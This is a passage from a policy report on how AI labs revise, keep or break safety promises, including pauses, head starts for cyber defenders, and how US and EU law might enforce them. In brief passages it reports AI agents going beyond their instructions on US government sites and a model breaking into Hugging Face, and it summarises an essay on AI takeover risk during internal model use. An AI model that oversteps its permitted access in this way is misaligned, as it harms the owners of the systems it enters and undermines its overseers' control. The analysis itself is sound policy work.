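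| Redefined threshold | In October 2024, Anthropic stops treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and makes it a prompt for more tests | Compare definitions and consequences, even where the names stay the same | Anthropic, in its changelog |
| New exception | In May 2025, Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard must stop | Search for new uses of "except", "unless" and "may" | Anthropic, in its changelog |
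| Missed date | Seoul signers with no published policy after February 2025 | Keep a calendar of what is due | METR |
| Silence | OpenAI publishes no figures for its 20% promise | Ask the company, then its current and former staff | Kahn |

Detecting the first three requires a copy of the old text. A reader can save each version on the day it appears, then run the old and new versions through a program that marks every difference, producing a "redline". Independent archives help if the company removes a page. One archive, AGORA, holds OpenAI's 2023 statement on frontier risks.

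A company's own list of changes is a good place to start, but OpenAI's omission in 2025 shows that it isn't enough. Anthropic keeps its past policies online and provides redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but lists none for version 3.0, the most important revision. The changelog entry for 3.0 just calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost all of the text as changed, so a written comparison like GovAI's is more useful.

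Keeping track of policy revisions takes work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, after four revisions in less than five months. METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies used version 2.2, so its coverage of Anthropic was out of date within three months.

Comparing texts can't reveal that a company is ignoring a promise it has kept in writing. Kahn needed insiders to learn that. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former staff who criticized the company could lose their shares. In its current policy, Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, which should make ignored promises easier to detect.

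### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 while Anthropic carried on, which the payoff table alone can't explain. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, so OpenAI would slow work on the model until it had them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

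On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. OpenAI's 2023 promise happened to use the same percentage, but did not state what it was a percentage of.

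Four days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* and released the model two days later.

A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Condon dates the decision to September 25, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later gave the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1. Outsiders can't tell which start date is right, because they can't see whether a lab is training a model.

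On September 28, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule that would require developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

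Some of this restraint probably served OpenAI's own interests. One of its models had broken into Hugging Face, so another incident would have been very damaging. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. OpenAI was also short of compute. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so pausing some training may have set it back less than usual. These factors would all reduce the 8 points for releasing first in the payoff table.

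Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China. If only American labs paused, the same problem would remain between countries.

The pauses are evidence that a lab can follow a burdensome rule. But they lasted about two weeks each and were meant to control OpenAI's own models rather than to give defenders time. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework it had just followed.

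Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview off general sale is closer to a defense-first promise, and it presumably cost the company a lot of revenue. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of restraint because, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026), the government asked for the restriction and wanted to approve access customer by customer.

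### The case against waiting

Holding a model back may also do harm. The main concern in *Beware delaying public deployment* is that an AI system could take control, either for goals its makers never intended or on behalf of a small group. On this view, the dangerous step happens inside the lab, when staff use a powerful model to build a more powerful one. The first model may pass its goals on to the second before the public has seen either.

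Delaying public release doesn't prevent that step, but it widens the gap between the models a lab has and the ones everyone else can study. Society then gets less warning, power becomes concentrated in fewer hands, and outside safety researchers have to work with older systems. The author guesses that a limited release like Glasswing misses most of the benefits of a public one, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

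The essay acknowledges that rivals can use a public model for their own research or train on its outputs. This speeds up the race, which the essay says may be the biggest drawback of releasing the model. The essay also accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect over the next one to five years is less clear, because a long delay followed by a large jump in capability could catch defenders unprepared.

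Defense-first promises are about the short term. The author makes an exception for anyone focused narrowly on human misuse over weeks or months, and a 75-day head start is meant to address roughly that problem. The argument therefore applies more strongly to an open-ended delay like the one for Mythos Preview than to a fixed head start.

The essay recommends delaying public release only if the lab also slows development and its own use of the model. A lab could partly meet this condition by promising not to use a new model for AI research until defenders have access. By the essay's dates, Anthropic had been using Mythos for six weeks when it announced Glasswing.

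### Learning or retreat?

All twelve policies in METR's comparison allow for updates, and they should, because some early rules turn out to be mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval pushed teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Counting this change as a broken promise would discourage labs from fixing their rules.

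Outsiders can judge whether a lab changed a promise because it learned something or because it was backing away by asking whether its reason would still hold if it had no rivals. Anthropic's reason for testing less often would still hold. Its finding that biology tests are ambiguous would too, though that seems a better argument for improving the tests or leaving a wider safety margin than for dropping a promise to pause. "Heightened competition" would not hold, because a rival's speed doesn't make a lab's own model any safer.

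Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, so a pause by one careful lab could make things worse. This may be true, but a lab could make that argument at any time about almost any rival. A lab that makes it should have to name the rival's model and show what protections that model lacks. OpenAI's 2025 clause comes closer to requiring this than Anthropic's policy does.

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard on May 14, 2025, and activated the standard the same month. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question mostly didn't depend on theft. This explanation is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the change would not have immediately benefited the company.

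Outsiders should also look at what replaces a deleted promise. The public learns more from Anthropic's risk reports than it did from the old policy, but the reports can't stop a release. The February 2026 revision therefore seems to reflect what Anthropic has learned about testing models, but also seems to weaken its commitment to pause.

### Have promises to defenders held up better?

The Glasswing promises have held so far, but they are only eight months old. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted almost two and a half years.

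As in the chemical industry, promises that also serve a company's own interests seem to last longest. Both labs have expanded their credits and less restricted models since the spring. Promises to hold a model back from everyone else haven't lasted as well. Anthropic's condition about safeguards held back Mythos-class models only until June 9, and its October offer to verified defenders doesn't include early access.

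Promises to defenders also have the advantage that people outside the company are waiting for them to be kept, while nobody in particular is waiting for a lab to pause. If OpenAI stopped providing credits, hundreds of organizations would notice and could complain. The Superalignment team noticed its missing compute too, but its members worked for OpenAI and had a lot to lose by speaking out.

This protection doesn't extend to totals, because each defender sees only its own share. Labs usually weaken promises about totals by not reporting them, as with the credits that Glasswing partners have used. Anthropic also weakened the description of its vulnerability ledger by no longer promising to publish hashes "immediately".

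OpenAI doesn't seem to expect voluntary promises to be enough. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published in October, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. OpenAI asks governments to require security measures from AI developers and to help slow the race with "interventions that shift incentives". In the payoff table, such an intervention would be a penalty large enough to make waiting worthwhile, which neither lab can impose on the other.

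## What happens to a lab that breaks such a promise?

If a lab writes a promise to defenders into its official safety framework and breaks it, a state or the EU may be able to fine it. If the promise was only in a blog post, the lab faces more risk from consumer protection law and its own contracts than from AI laws.

Suppose a lab announces that defenders will get its next model 60 days before general release. It gives 150 organizations access on March 1, 2027, releases the model to everyone on March 11, and says nothing about the missing 50 days. The defenders will notice, though confidentiality terms may stop them from complaining in public.

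| Route | Does it cover the promise? | Who could learn of the breach | Who could act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably only if it is in the safety framework | Readers of the lab's reports; officials, through staff | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | The same, plus a new state office | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
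| EU AI Act | If the lab presents the head start as a way to reduce risk | The EU's AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US deception law | If it is specific and matters to customers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by demanding documents | FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking the order |
| Contract | If the contract includes it | Each defender | Each defender | Proven losses, or a sum agreed in advance |
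| Securities law | If the lab misled investors | Investors, often after bad news | Investors and regulators | Mainly investors' losses |

### California's law depends on the framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, and they break the law if they do not comply with it. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

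But the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". Head starts mostly protect against criminals who supervise a model as they use it to find flaws and write exploits. California therefore doesn't require labs to promise defenders anything, and our lab probably hasn't violated SB 53 if its promise appeared only in a blog post.

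If the 60-day clause were in the framework, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case. But the lab might reply that the clause concerned ordinary hacking and so wasn't legally part of the framework.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. Saying nothing is harder to punish, but a large developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, including the steps it took to fulfill its framework. A report that claimed full compliance would be false, and one that didn't mention the head start would arguably be incomplete. The lab could defend a false statement by showing that it was made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

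The reports could also help outsiders work out when the head start began. In SB 53, "deploy" includes giving a model to a third party for use, so the lab's report would probably be due by March 1, when defenders got access. The lab could avoid this by arguing that defenders got access mainly to evaluate the model, since the definition excludes access for that purpose.

A lab can also weaken its promise legally. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently cut a promised 60 days to 10 on March 11 and not tell the public until April 10.

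Staff could report the breach sooner, but the law's special protection covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An account manager who runs the defender program might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, one of the late changes that *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Such reports are exempt from public records requests, so the state could know about the breach for years without the public finding out.

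### New York, Illinois and the threat of preemption

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's rules, including the narrow definition of a cyberattack. As in California, then, a promise to defenders matters mainly if it is in the developer's framework. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which could make vague frameworks harder to defend. The act has no whistleblower section of its own.

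The most promising difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It can write rules and consider further publication requirements, so it might be able to make labs publish the dates when they gave defenders access.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with the same maximum fines as New York's, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 and publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. The audits cover model risks and mitigations, so an auditor would have good reason to check a 60-day head start that the framework listed as a mitigation, but not one promised only in a blog post.

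Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI rules, but an order can't repeal a state law by itself. In June, two House members proposed a three-year ban on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law.

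### Europe's larger fines

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they do this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it.

A promise to defenders fits more easily here than in California. The Code covers the risk that a model will help people carry out large cyberattacks, even if those people supervise it. Its possible safeguards include giving vetted users access first and offering tools that help others reduce the risk, but it doesn't set a minimum head start.

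A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. If our lab had described the promised 60 days there, the Office could compare them with the release date. Breaking the Code isn't itself an offense, so the Commission would still have to show that the lab had failed in its legal duty to reduce risk or had supplied incorrect information. That is harder than comparing dates, because the lab could argue that its other safeguards were enough.

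The public might learn less than in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. If a lab made a promise in a blog post but never mentioned it to the AI Office, the promise would probably have no direct legal force under the Act.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

The FTC can act against a company without a special AI law. It treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The customers can be businesses, so a hospital that joined our lab's program because of the 60 days would count as a customer.

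A promise such as "Defenders will have this model for 60 days before general release" is specific enough to test, but "We put defenders first" probably isn't, because courts treat vague boasts as sales talk that nobody should rely on. Most of the promises in 2026 fall between the two. If a lab promises something "in the coming weeks", the FTC has some basis for a case after two years, but not after two months.

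A lab can make a promise sincerely and then change its mind, so breaking a promise isn't necessarily deceptive. The FTC would have a better case if the lab never intended to wait, or if it left the promise on its website after deciding not to wait. For example, if our lab chose its release date on March 5, it misled readers for six days. The FTC would need internal messages to show this.

The FTC has the power to demand documents from labs. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer and that the agency confirmed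 it was looking for possible consumer protection violations. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

There is no public sign that the FTC is investigating promises to defenders. But many of those promises appear in companies' marketing, so the agency may already have some of the relevant documents. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users about how safe its chatbot was. The case isn't about promises to defenders, but it shows that officials are willing to test safety claims in court.

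For a first offense, the FTC usually gets an order telling the company to stop, with no fine, but breaking that order can be very expensive. Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2011 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. Our lab might therefore pay nothing the first time it falls 50 days short, but then have a strong reason to keep its next promise.

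### Contracts, insurers and investors

Contracts could give defenders much more power than any of these laws, but only if a lab agrees to the terms. Anthropic's published terms for its verification program do not guarantee defenders a head start, and they let the company withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

Even with a 60-day clause, a defender would struggle to prove what it lost, because it would have to show that 50 more days would have prevented a particular attack. The contract could avoid this by setting a reasonable sum per missing day in advance. At $10,000 a day, our lab would owe each defender $500,000, or $75 million across all 150. Defenders could sue without waiting for a regulator, but those that depend on the lab for the next model might not want to.

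Government buyers have more bargaining power. They could make a head start for defenders a condition of buying a lab's models. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal payment can owe three times the government's loss, and private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Such a case would succeed only if the promise was important to the purchase and the lab lied about keeping it. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for state AI vendors as an example of how purchasing rules can influence a wider market.

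The firm also warns that voluntary practices can become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects. If most labs gave defenders 60 days, a hacked hospital could argue that a lab giving 10 was negligent. The hospital would still have to prove that the attacker used that lab's model and that the lost time mattered.

An insurer could ask a lab to confirm in writing that it gave defenders a head start, and refuse some claims if the statement was false. This would hurt the lab only if it needed to make a claim. Insurers also often exclude deliberate misconduct, so insurance seems better suited to encouraging good records than to punishing a lab that breaks its promise.

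Lawsuits by investors may become more important as AI companies sell shares to the public. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC's demand for testimony reached Anthropic on the day it was presenting its planned share sale. In the US, people who buy shares in an initial public offering can generally sue over a material false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover these offerings. People who buy shares later usually have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

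Investors may have little reason to sue a lab that breaks its promise. Releasing a model 50 days early brings in revenue sooner, so shareholders could gain from the breach until a regulator or a large customer reacts. Even when shareholders do sue, they are protecting the share price, which may not protect the water utilities that an early release could expose to attack.

### Who can sue for the public?

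Suppose criminals use our lab's model on March 20 to shut down a town's water system. The residents are harmed, but they had no contract with the lab and probably never read its promise. To sue in federal court, each would need a concrete injury traceable to the lab. A resident whose water supply was only less secure for 50 days would almost certainly not meet that requirement.

The three state laws don't fill this gap. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek fines when a developer breaks its framework. New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue, and it leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In the EU, companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, but that right doesn't extend to a hospital that only uses the model.

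The public therefore depends on a few officials with limited staff and many other cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without that information, an attorney general might not know there was a case, though having it wouldn't guarantee action.

### Do penalties make labs promise less?

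Supporters of penalties argue that a promise means little if breaking it has no consequences. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments. The argument is reasonable, but the state fines are too small to give companies much reason to keep their promises. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the main rules to apply, earns $1 million in about 18 hours.

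Suppose a lab made an extra $100 million by releasing a model early and had a 50% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make waiting more profitable. California could impose that much only by counting more than 200 separate violations. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue, which comes to $200 million for a company with revenue of about $6.7 billion, but it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offense.

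But fines for broken promises could lead companies to promise less. SB 53 encourages this because it penalizes a lab for missing its own 60-day target but not for having no target. A lab that promises defenders 60 days of early access and delivers 59 is in a worse legal position than one that writes "we will seek to give defenders meaningful early access."

Anthropic's behavior offers some support for this worry, though the timing of one company's decisions can't settle the question. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed the voluntary policy's promise to pause. Anthropic may have separated the documents to limit its legal exposure. But none of the reasons it gave for the later change concerned fines, and a company worried only about fines would have had less reason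 to weaken the voluntary document.

Companies care about the size of penalties. California's lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith defense, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. New York also cut its maximum fines by 90% for both first and repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Lobbying against fines doesn't show that companies would promise less if the larger fines became law.

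Still, SB 53 hasn't stopped labs from making large promises. OpenAI pledged $1 billion to defenders eight months after the law took effect. But that promise was outside the framework, and OpenAI called its six-month deadline a target. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of what labs will promise when a specific fine is attached.

The gene-synthesis industry suggests a way around the problem. Some French suppliers adopted better screening after publicity about a rule with criminal penalties, which they couldn't escape by promising less. Governments could similarly require reporting regardless of what labs promise. New York's new office, for example, could try to require every large developer to publish when defenders first got a model, how many had it, and when general release began. Even a lab that had promised nothing would then have to disclose if it gave defenders no head start. The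 office might first have to show that this information is relevant to catastrophic risk, and the law's narrow definition of a cyberattack could make that difficult.
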